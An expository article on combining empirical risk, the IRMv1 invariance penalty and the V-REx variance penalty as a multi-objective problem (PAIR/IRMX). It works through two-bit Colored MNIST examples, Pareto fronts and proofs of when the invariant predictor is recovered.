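# Combining empirical risk, invariance and variance penalties as a multi-objective training problem

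## The three losses and the predictor they are meant to find

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy when the data they meet in use differ from their training data. Out-of-distribution generalization means keeping accuracy despite such a change. One family of methods takes training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and penalises a model for relying on patterns that hold in one source but weaken in another. Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization (PAIR), a method in this family, trains a model on three losses at once: the average error, a penalty on features whose best classifier changes from source to source, and a penalty on unequal error between sources. Because these losses conflict, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, treat them as separate objectives and choose a compromise by stating a preference between them, instead of adding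 them up with fixed weights.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the underlying problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but the difference in its strength is evidence that it is unreliable. Shuffling the two sets of photographs together discards that evidence.

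### Environments, risk and the aim

An environment $e$ is one source of data, with its own probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e[\ell(f(X), Y)],$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function such as squared error. Training uses a set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ of $m$ environments. The test environment can be any member of a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, and the aim is low risk in the worst of them:

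$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R_e(f).$$

The predictor $f = w \circ \varphi$ has two parts. The featurizer $\varphi$ turns an input into features, and the classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $\varphi$ is usually everything up to the last layer, and $w$ is the last, linear layer.

Nobody can compute the maximum above, because most of $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is unseen. Some assumption has to connect the training environments to the rest, here that certain features relate to the label in the same way everywhere. A regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why such features are useful. Let $X_1$ be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $X_2$ be $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Environments differ in $\sigma^2$, and they may also interfere with $X_2$. Least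 squares on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 whatever $\sigma^2$ is. Least squares on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$, and 0.05 and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. The fit on both variables has the lower training error, but its predictions are far off in an environment that sets $X_2$ to a million. The only linear rule whose worst-case risk stays finite is $\hat{Y} = X_1$. A feature like $X_2$ is usually called spurious.

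Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the default way to train a model, ignores the division into environments and minimises the average loss over all the training data. With environments of equal size the ERM loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{ERM}}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(f).$$

In the regression above, ERM puts most of its weight on $X_2$.

### The two-bit environments and Colored MNIST

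Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to two binary features, which makes it simple enough to work by hand. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ with its sign flipped with probability $\alpha$, and $X_2$ is a copy flipped with probability $\beta_e$. $X_1$ is the stable feature because $\alpha$ is the same in every environment, while $X_2$ is spurious because $\beta_e$ varies. Each environment is written as a pair $(\alpha, \beta_e)$.

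The two bits stand for shape and colour in Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They coloured each image red or green according to the final label, with an error rate of 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. In two-bit notation, the training environments are $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$, and the test environment is $(0.25, 0.9)$. A model that ignores colour can reach at most 75% accuracy.

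Kamath and colleagues introduced a modified Colored MNIST, which Chen and colleagues adopted as a test case. Its training environments are $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$, and a model that ignores colour can reach at most 90% accuracy. Shape predicts the label better than colour does in the modified task, whereas colour is the better predictor in both training environments of the original. Although this should make the modified task easier, it is the one on which the IRMv1 penalty, defined below, favours the wrong predictor.

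In the original case with squared loss $\ell = \tfrac12 (f(X) - Y)^2$, the best prediction for any input is the conditional mean of $Y$. ERM pools the two environments, and in the pooled data the colour disagrees with the label 15% of the time. For an image with $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, the label $+1$ has relative weight $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ and the label $-1$ has $0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$, so the prediction is $0.6 / 0.675 = 0.889$. The other entries are calculated in the same way. The invariant predictor uses $X_1$ alone and outputs $(1 - 2\alpha) X_1 = 0.5\,X_1$.

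| Input | ERM predictor | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1 = 1,\ X_2 = 1$ | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 = 1,\ X_2 = -1$ | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 = -1,\ X_2 = 1$ | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| $X_1 = -1,\ X_2 = -1$ | −0.889 | −0.5 |

The sign of the ERM prediction always follows the colour. This lowers its risk in the training environments, to 0.167 in $(0.25, 0.1)$ and 0.269 in $(0.25, 0.2)$, compared with 0.375 in both for the invariant predictor. When the colour correlation flips, at $\beta_e = 0.9$, the ERM predictor gives the wrong class 90% of the time and its risk rises to 0.985. The invariant predictor's risk stays at 0.375, and even a predictor that always outputs zero does better than ERM, with a risk of 0.5.

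### Invariant risk minimization and its two relaxations

Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea of a stable feature into a condition on the featurizer. A featurizer $\varphi$ yields an invariant predictor if a single classifier $w$ on top of it is optimal in every environment. For squared and logistic loss, this means that $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \varphi(X) = z]$ is the same in all environments for every feature value $z$ that they share.

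In the two-bit problem, $X_1$ passes the invariance check because the mean of $Y$ given $X_1 = 1$ is 0.5 in both training environments. $X_2$ fails because the mean given $X_2 = 1$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. Using both bits also fails, because the mean given $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$ is $-0.5$ in one environment and $-0.14$ in the other. A featurizer that maps every input to the same value passes, since $Y$ averages zero in every environment, but it is useless for prediction.

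Invariant risk minimization (IRM) minimises the total risk among the predictors that pass:

$$\min_{w, \varphi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(w \circ \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \varphi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

This is a two-level problem. Checking whether a given $\varphi$ is admissible requires solving a separate training problem in each environment, and $\varphi$ changes at every step. This is infeasible for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues relaxed the problem in two stages.

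The first relaxation restricts the classifier. Suppose $w$ must be linear. Then nothing changes if $w$ is a single number that multiplies a one-dimensional output, because the set of predictors that pass is the same for a scalar as for a linear classifier of any dimension. The featurizer can absorb that number, which leaves $w$ fixed at 1 and $\varphi$ as the whole predictor. For a convex loss, 1 is the best multiplier exactly when the derivative of the risk with respect to the multiplier is zero there. Kamath and colleagues write the result as IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$, with $\mathcal{S}$ for scalar:

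$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(\varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R_e(w \cdot \varphi) = 0 \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

With squared loss, the constraint is $\mathbb{E}_e[\varphi(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[\varphi(X) Y]$, which means that rescaling the output would not lower the error in any training environment. Every invariant predictor meets this condition, but so do some predictors that are not invariant, because rescaling is only one of the changes an unrestricted classifier could make.

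The second relaxation, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty that gradient descent can handle:

$$\min_{\varphi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \Big( R_e(\varphi) + \lambda \, \big| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R_e(w \cdot \varphi) \big|^2 \Big).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the problem is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it becomes IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$.

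In the two-bit example, the best multiplier for the ERM predictor is 1.07 in $(0.25, 0.1)$, where the colour is more reliable than in the pooled data, and 0.92 in $(0.25, 0.2)$, where it is less reliable. The derivatives at 1 are about $-0.042$ and $+0.042$, so the penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.0036. For the invariant predictor, both sides of the squared-loss condition equal 0.25 in each environment, so the penalty is zero.

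A squared gradient avoids two defects of the more obvious measure of invariance, the distance between $w$ and the classifier that would be optimal in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried that distance on their regression example, with a featurizer that passes on $X_1$ unchanged and multiplies $X_2$ by a factor $c$, so that $c = 0$ is the invariant solution. As $c$ approaches zero, the least-squares coefficient on the shrunken feature grows without bound, so the distance jumps at $c = 0$, the point that training should reach. The distance also falls towards zero as $c$ becomes very large.

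Fixing $w$ at 1 also prevents training from driving the penalty toward zero without changing the predictions. If $w$ were free, training could do this by multiplying the features by a tiny number and dividing the classifier by the same number.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, started from the worst-case aim instead of the classifier. An existing approach, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimises the largest training risk, which is the same as minimising the worst risk over all mixtures of the training environments. These mixtures only interpolate between the environments, so in the two-bit example they cover colour error rates from 0.1 to 0.2. The group DRO solution is the best predictor for the rate 0.2. That predictor's sign still follows the colour, and its loss in the flipped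 environment is 0.834.

Risk extrapolation (REx) allows some of the weights in the mixture to be negative. The minimax form is

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f) = \max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \lambda_e R_e(f) = (1 - m \lambda_{\min}) \max_{e} R_e(f) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e} R_e(f).$$

Setting $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ recovers group DRO. A negative $\lambda_{\min}$ puts extra weight on the worst environment's risk and subtracts the risks of the others, so any gap between them increases the loss.

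Negative weights on data have a concrete meaning in the two-bit problem. The distribution of an environment $(0.25, \beta_e)$ is linear in $\beta_e$, so the risk of any fixed predictor is too. The weights $-7$ on $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $8$ on $(0.25, 0.2)$ sum to 1, and they give $-7 \times 0.1 + 8 \times 0.2 = 0.9$, which is the flipped test environment. Applying the same weights to the ERM predictor's training risks, 0.167 and 0.269, gives its test loss of 0.985, up to rounding. The invariant predictor has a risk of 0.375 in both environments, so every such combination is also 0.375. Minimax REx with $\lambda_{\min} = -7$ thus covers the test environment without any data from it. It also covers the opposite extreme, a colour error rate of $-0.6$, which no real environment can have. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolated distributions can contain negative probabilities.

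As $\lambda_{\min}$ goes to minus infinity, minimax REx enforces equal risk in all training environments. One can pursue equality more directly by penalising the variance of the risks, and Krueger and colleagues found this variant, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective:

$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(f) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} R_e(f) + \gamma \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_e(f)\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{e} \big(R_e(f) - \bar R(f)\big)^2,$$

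where $\bar R(f)$ is the mean of the training risks and $\gamma \ge 0$ sets the strength. The ERM predictor's two risks each lie 0.051 from their mean, so its V-REx penalty is 0.0026. The invariant predictor's penalty is zero.

Training can reduce the variance penalty by raising the risk in the easiest environment. This is sometimes right, because the invariant predictor has higher risk than the ERM predictor in both training environments. But equal risk is the wrong target when one environment is simply noisier than another, and Krueger and colleagues report that IRM handles such data while REx performs poorly.

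### Three losses as one vector

The objective that Chen and colleagues call IRMX places the three quantities side by side:

$$\min_{\varphi} \; \big(L_{\mathrm{ERM}}, \; L_{\mathrm{IRM}}, \; L_{\mathrm{VREx}}\big), \qquad L_{\mathrm{IRM}} = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \big|\nabla_{w \mid w = 1} R_e(w \cdot \varphi)\big|^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{VREx}} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_e(\varphi)\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\big).$$

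Minimising a vector requires a rule for comparing vectors, and multi-objective optimization uses dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every loss and strictly better on at least one. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss vectors of the Pareto optimal solutions. The two-bit environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ provide a small example.

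| Predictor | $L_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{IRM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$ | Loss at $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.218 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 | 0.985 |
| Invariant | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Always zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The invariant predictor dominates the zero predictor because it has the same penalties and a lower average loss. Neither the ERM predictor nor the invariant predictor dominates the other, since the ERM predictor has the lower average loss and the invariant predictor has the lower penalties. Both are Pareto optimal. No predictor has a lower average loss than the ERM predictor, and no predictor with both penalties at zero has an average loss below 0.375. Many compromises between these two predictors are also Pareto optimal. Their losses in the flipped environment differ widely, but the training losses alone do not determine which one to choose.

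In PAIR, the user chooses among Pareto optimal points by setting a preference vector, which has one positive number per loss. An existing solver, exact Pareto optimal search (EPO), then looks for the Pareto optimal point at which multiplying each loss by its number gives the same value. For example, with an average loss, one penalty and the preference $(1, 3)$, a point on the front with average loss 0.3 and penalty 0.1 qualifies, because $1 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 0.1$. So the larger a loss's number, the smaller that loss is relative to the others. In the more familiar weighted sum, the weights set how much one loss may rise in exchange for a one-unit fall in another, but they do not fix the final ratio between the losses.

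### How the three-part objective arose

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced IRM in 2019 and proved that, for linear data, invariance across the training environments extends to all others if there are enough training environments and they vary sufficiently. They left the nonlinear case open. Krueger and colleagues introduced REx in 2020. In the Colored MNIST experiment, they replaced IRM's penalty with their own penalties, kept IRM's settings and reached similar accuracy.

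*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) constructs a predictor that nearly solves the IRMv1 problem and nearly matches IRM on the training environments, yet does no better than ERM on environments far from them. The example relies on training environments that barely overlap, so that a featurizer can memorise each one. The two-bit counterexample of Kamath et al. (2021) was harder to dismiss because it doesn't need this separation. It stays close to the task that motivated IRM, assumes unlimited data, and persists when more environments of the same kind are added. By then, in tests on the DomainBed benchmark suite, no method had reliably beaten ERM.

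PAIR was a response to these results. Chen and colleagues first presented it in a poster at a 2022 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they recast IRM as a multi-objective problem and tested the idea on Colored MNIST. Their full paper, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, applies the multi-objective view to out-of-distribution training more generally. It also adds experiments on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts, and a rule for choosing between trained models.

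## Choosing the losses: why the variance penalty is added

A multi-objective solver can only return points on the Pareto front of its losses, so if the invariant predictor lies off that front, no preference vector or set of weights will produce it. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the losses before the solver. They added the V-REx penalty because the Pareto front of average risk and the IRMv1 penalty can leave out the invariant predictor.

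### A predictor that uses colour and has no IRMv1 penalty

The clearest case is the modified Colored MNIST of Kamath and colleagues, reduced to two bits, with squared loss and unlimited data. The training environments are $(0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.25)$. Correlations are easier to work with here than error rates, so let

$$a = 1 - 2\alpha = \mathbb{E}[X_1 Y], \qquad b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X_2 Y].$$

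In this example $a = 0.8$, while $b_e$ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second.

We first consider odd predictors, whose output changes sign when both inputs do. On two bits, these are the linear predictors $f = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$. The ERM predictor and the invariant predictor are both odd, because flipping every sign in the data leaves the distribution unchanged.

For an odd predictor, the condition for a zero IRMv1 penalty, $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ in each training environment, becomes

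$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 a b_e w_1 w_2 = a w_1 + b_e w_2.$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves $2 a w_1 w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, and the original equation then gives $w_1 = 0$, the zero predictor, or $w_1 = a$, the invariant predictor. The other way is $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, which gives two more solutions:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

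Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, contributed this derivation to the paper by Kamath and colleagues, who had first found the solutions numerically.

The extra solutions exist because a more reliable colour has two effects on a predictor that uses it. The output agrees with the label more often, which favours a larger multiplier. But $X_1$ and $X_2$ also agree with each other more often, so the output is already larger, which favours a smaller multiplier. At $w_1 = 1/(2a)$ the two effects cancel, so the same multiplier is best in every environment even though the predictor relies on a spurious feature.

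For $a = 0.8$ the solution with positive $w_2$ is $w_1 = 0.625$ and $w_2 = 0.331$. It has the lowest average risk of the four solutions, so IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ (the limit of IRMv1 for a very large penalty weight) selects it.

| | ERM | IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at $X_1 = 1,\ X_2 = 1$ | 0.9375 | 0.9557 | 0.8 |
| Output at $X_1 = 1,\ X_2 = -1$ | 0.4464 | 0.2943 | 0.8 |
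| Risk in $(0.1, 0.2)$ | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.18 |
| Risk in $(0.1, 0.25)$ | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.18 |
| Risk in $(0.1, 0.9)$ | 0.304 | 0.382 | 0.18 |

(For ERM in the last row, Kamath and colleagues print 0.28, but the outputs in the table give 0.304.)

All three outputs have the same sign as $X_1$, so each predictor is 90% accurate in every environment, but their confidence differs. In the flipped environment the colour usually contradicts the shape, and when it does, the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor outputs only 0.29 where 0.8 would be right.

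IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ thus depends on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the flipped environment. Kamath and colleagues found that as the IRMv1 weight grows, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor and relies steadily more on $X_2$.

### Why no trade-off between two losses can fix this

The IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor has an average risk of $0.159$, compared with $0.18$ for the invariant predictor, and both have an IRMv1 penalty of $0$. The IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor therefore dominates the invariant one, so the invariant predictor is not on the Pareto front. A better optimizer or a more careful choice of weights would not fix this, because it would still lead to a point on that front.

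Reweighting the environments doesn't help either. The IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor has lower risk than the invariant predictor in both training environments, so its weighted average risk is also lower for any non-negative weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the invariant predictor is still not on the Pareto front when each environment's risk is a separate objective alongside the IRMv1 penalty.

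### How widely the failure occurs

The extra odd solutions are real numbers only if $a^2 > 1/2$, that is, if

$$\alpha < \frac12 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt2} \approx 0.1464 \quad \text{or} \quad \alpha > \frac12 + \frac{1}{2\sqrt2} \approx 0.8536.$$

For the failure to occur, one of them must also have a lower average risk than the invariant predictor. When $\alpha$ is below the lower cutoff, the solution with positive $w_2$ does if the mean colour error rate $\bar\beta$ of the training environments satisfies

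$$\bar\beta < \frac12 - \frac{a}{2}\sqrt{2a^2 - 1}.$$

The training pair above has a mean of 0.225, which is below the bound of 0.288 at $\alpha = 0.1$ but above the bound of 0.146 at $\alpha = 0.05$. If $\bar\beta$ exceeds 0.712 at $\alpha = 0.1$, the mirror-image solution with negative $w_2$ is selected instead.

Adding more environments of the same kind can only shift $\bar\beta$; it does not remove the extra solutions. The derivative that IRMv1 penalises is a linear function of $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta_e$, it is zero at all of them.

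The cutoffs 0.1464 and 0.8536 apply to odd predictors, but a neural network need not be odd. Without that restriction, the failure covers a somewhat wider range of $\alpha$. For example, in the environments $(0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.2)$, a predictor with outputs 0.771 at $(1, 1)$, 0.546 at $(1, -1)$, −0.546 at $(-1, 1)$ and −0.432 at $(-1, -1)$ has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, up to rounding. Its average risk is 0.318, slightly below the invariant predictor's 0.32. The wider range ends at $\alpha = 0.25$, the value in the original Colored MNIST, so the invariant predictor stays on the two-loss front in that task.

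Logistic loss has the same weakness over a narrower range of $\alpha$. Kamath and colleagues found extra solutions for $\alpha$ below 0.077. With the training environments $(0.05, 0.1)$ and $(0.05, 0.2)$, the invariant predictor outputs $\pm 2.94$. IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ instead selects a predictor that outputs 4.98 when both bits are 1 and 0.90 when only $X_1$ is 1.

They also trained neural networks on the corresponding images, in 100 runs per method with random settings. On the original task, IRMv1 had clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the modified task, the two were about equal, and for both methods the run with the best training objective had a test loss close to that of the zero predictor. The two-bit calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse than ERM on the modified task. The results matched this prediction better with a network that had separate branches for digit and colour, which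 is closer to the two-bit problem.

### What the variance penalty changes

The IRMv1 penalty is zero for the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor, but the predictor's risk differs between environments. Since $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, its risk in an environment is $\frac14 - \frac12 w_2 b_e$, which rises by 0.33 for each unit of $\beta_e$. The risks in the two training environments therefore differ by 0.017. Extending the same line to $\beta_e = 0.9$ gives the loss of 0.382 in the table.

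Chen and colleagues motivate the V-REx penalty by this kind of extrapolation. A predictor that is optimal in every training environment is also a stationary point of the negatively weighted combinations that REx uses. In the example, the weights $-5$ and $6$ give an environment with $\beta_e = 0.5$, where colour is a coin flip. The invariant predictor's risk there is 0.18, while the risk of the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor rises to 0.25. Penalising the gap between the two training risks directly targets this increase.

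| Predictor | $L_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{IRM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.156 | $3.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ | 0.159 | 0 | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Invariant | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

With the third column, the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor no longer dominates the invariant one, because it is worse on the V-REx penalty. The margin is tiny, however, and this matters as soon as someone adds the losses up with fixed weights. The IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor is ahead by 0.0209 in average risk and behind by 0.0000684 in variance. A weighted sum therefore prefers the invariant predictor only if the V-REx weight exceeds

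$$\frac{0.0209}{0.0000684} \approx 306.$$

Summing the risks instead of averaging them, as the original V-REx objective does, doubles this threshold.

The threshold of 306 comes from comparing only these two predictors, but a third predictor minimises the weighted sum. With only the V-REx penalty added to the ERM loss, and only odd predictors allowed, the minimiser at a weight of 306 still gives colour a coefficient of 0.18 and has a loss of 0.257 in the flipped environment. At a weight of 10,000, the coefficient is 0.026 and the loss is 0.188. No finite weights on the two penalties recover the invariant predictor exactly. Both penalties are sums of squares, so they have zero gradient where they reach zero, while using a little colour still lowers the average risk.

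### The proof that two zero penalties are enough

The invariant predictor is on the three-loss front if no predictor with both penalties at zero has a lower average risk. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that, among odd predictors in the two-bit environments, only the zero predictor and the invariant predictor have both penalties at zero. The proof for squared loss follows.

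Zero IRMv1 penalty means $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ in every training environment. Since $Y^2 = 1$, the risk then simplifies to

$$R_e(f) = \tfrac12\big(1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}_e[fY] + \mathbb{E}_e[f^2]\big) = \tfrac12\big(1 - \mathbb{E}_e[fY]\big).$$

Zero V-REx penalty means that $R_e(f)$ is the same in every training environment. So $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]$ is the same too, and with it $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$.

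Now write $f_{+-}$ for the output at $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$, and name the other three outputs in the same way. Both expectations are linear in $\beta_e$, so they can only agree at two different values of $\beta_e$ if the coefficient of $\beta_e$ is zero. For $\alpha \neq \frac12$ this gives

$$f_{++} - f_{--} = f_{+-} - f_{-+}, \qquad f_{++}^2 + f_{--}^2 = f_{+-}^2 + f_{-+}^2.$$

If $f$ is odd, then $f_{--} = -f_{++}$ and $f_{-+} = -f_{+-}$, and the first equation becomes $f_{++} = f_{+-}$. The output then does not depend on colour, so $f = pX_1$ for some number $p$. Substituting this into the IRMv1 condition gives $p^2 = (1 - 2\alpha)\,p$, so $p$ is either 0 or $1 - 2\alpha$. Minimising the ERM loss selects $p = 1 - 2\alpha$, which is the invariant predictor.

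Two training environments with different values of $\beta_e$ are enough to force the coefficients to zero. In the logistic case, equal risks likewise force $f_{++} = f_{+-}$, and the IRMv1 condition then leaves $p = 0$ or $p = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$.

The variance penalty could also exclude the invariant predictor itself if that predictor's risk differs between environments. Chen and colleagues show that, for squared loss, an invariant predictor has equal risk everywhere if $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$ and the distribution of its features are the same in all environments. The two-bit environments satisfy both conditions, because $Y^2$ is always 1 and $X_1$ is equally often $+1$ and $-1$. Other data may not satisfy them, for example if the labels are noisier in one environment than in another.

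### What the proof assumes

In the main text, Chen and colleagues state that IRMX yields the same invariant predictors as IRM for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, without mentioning oddness. In the appendix, they prove this only for odd or linear predictors $f$, and they note that without this restriction the conditions leave a whole circle of solutions.

A change of variables makes these solutions visible. Any function of two bits has the form $f = uX_1 + vX_2 + c + mX_1X_2$. The two equations above hold when $v = 0$ and either $c$ or $m$ is zero. The IRMv1 condition then becomes

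$$u^2 + c^2 = au \quad \text{or} \quad u^2 + m^2 = au.$$

These are two circles, and they meet at the zero predictor, $u = 0$, and the invariant predictor, $u = a$.

Some of these solutions depend on colour. With $a = 0.8$, the predictor with $u = m = 0.4$ outputs $0.8\,X_1$ when $X_2 = 1$ and zero when $X_2 = -1$, like a classifier that uses the digit only when the image is green. In every environment, half of the images are green and half are red. The predictor's risk is 0.18 on the green images and 0.5 on the red ones, so its average risk is 0.34 in every environment. Both of its penalties are zero, but it is not an invariant predictor, because the mean label given $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ changes with $\beta_e$.

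So without oddness, the two named predictors are not the only ones with zero penalties. On both circles the risk is $\frac12(1 - au)$, and $au$ is largest at $u = a$. The invariant predictor is therefore still the unique solution with the least risk, 0.18 in the example, and it stays on the Pareto front. But the ERM loss has to select it from a continuum of solutions, instead of from two points as in the odd case.

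Assuming population losses, meaning exact expectations instead of sample averages, is more serious in practice. The invariant predictor's loss on a single example is 0.02 when the shape matches the label and 1.62 when it does not. With 1,000 examples per environment, sampling noise alone gives it an expected V-REx penalty of about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$. This is more than the IRM$_{\mathcal{S}}$ predictor's exact penalty of $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$, so penalties estimated from a sample of that size can easily rank the two predictors in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues therefore allow penalties up to small tolerances instead of requiring them to be zero, which enlarges the set of acceptable solutions and makes the choice between them depend on the preference vector.

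### Is the IRMv1 penalty still needed?

The proof uses both penalties, but in the two-bit environments the V-REx penalty alone can be enough to select the invariant predictor. Because risk is linear in $\beta_e$, a predictor with equal risk in two training environments has the same risk in every environment, including the one with $\beta_e = 0.5$. In that environment colour is pure noise, so no predictor has lower risk than the invariant predictor. An equal-risk predictor therefore can't have lower average training risk than the invariant predictor, and with squared loss the invariant predictor is the only equal-risk predictor that reaches this minimum. The argument holds for every $\alpha$ and does not require oddness.

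The V-REx penalty alone is also zero for some other predictors. Odd predictors with $w_1 = 1/a$ have the same risk in every environment, whatever their coefficient on colour. In the example, however, their risk is at least 0.281, so the ERM loss rules them out.

This sufficiency extends beyond the two-bit example. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves a theorem for linear models in which environments come from interventions that set an input variable to a chosen value. If the data contain all the causes of $Y$, the noise in $Y$ does not depend on the inputs, and each input variable has three distinct interventions, then a predictor with equal squared error in all environments must have the true causal coefficients. For any other predictor, the risks could be equal only if every value set by the interventions solved the same quadratic equation, which has at most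 two solutions. Three distinct interventions therefore rule that predictor out, but the guarantee does not hold with fewer environments.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone resolves the two-bit failure, but they argue for keeping IRMv1 on empirical grounds. They trained on Colored MNIST with the environments $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, \beta)$ and made the two more alike by moving $\beta$ towards 0.1. V-REx's performance fell more sharply than IRMv1's. They explain that the gradient of the variance vanishes as the spurious feature varies less between environments, while IRMv1 still provides a signal. Small batches make the problem worse because noise in the estimated risks can hide a small true difference.

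The first half of this explanation is correct, because every predictor has a V-REx penalty of zero when the two environments are identical. The second half is weaker, because the IRMv1 penalty at the ERM predictor shrinks at the same rate as the V-REx penalty when the environments become more similar. If training starts with ERM alone, the penalties begin to dominate roughly at this predictor. Its best multiplier on the pooled data is 1, so the derivatives of the two environments' risks with respect to the multiplier are equal in size and opposite in sign, and both shrink with the difference between the environments. The table gives the exact penalties of the ERM predictor under squared loss.

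| Training environments | $L_{\mathrm{IRM}}$ | $L_{\mathrm{VREx}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.2)$ | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.15)$ | 0.0012 | 0.0008 |
| $(0.25, 0.1)$ and $(0.25, 0.11)$ | 0.000060 | 0.000039 |

When the gap between the colour error rates falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the IRMv1 penalty shrinks by a factor of 60 and the V-REx penalty by a factor of 67. For small gaps, both penalties and their gradients at the ERM predictor are proportional to the square of the gap.

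Away from the ERM predictor, IRMv1 still provides a signal when all the environments are identical, while V-REx does not. For example, a predictor whose outputs are twice as large as they should be has a positive IRMv1 penalty. But the ERM loss already corrects the scale, and this signal carries no information about which feature is spurious, because that information can only come from a difference between environments. The signal might still help training indirectly, for instance by steadying the size of the outputs, but the experiment does not isolate such an effect.

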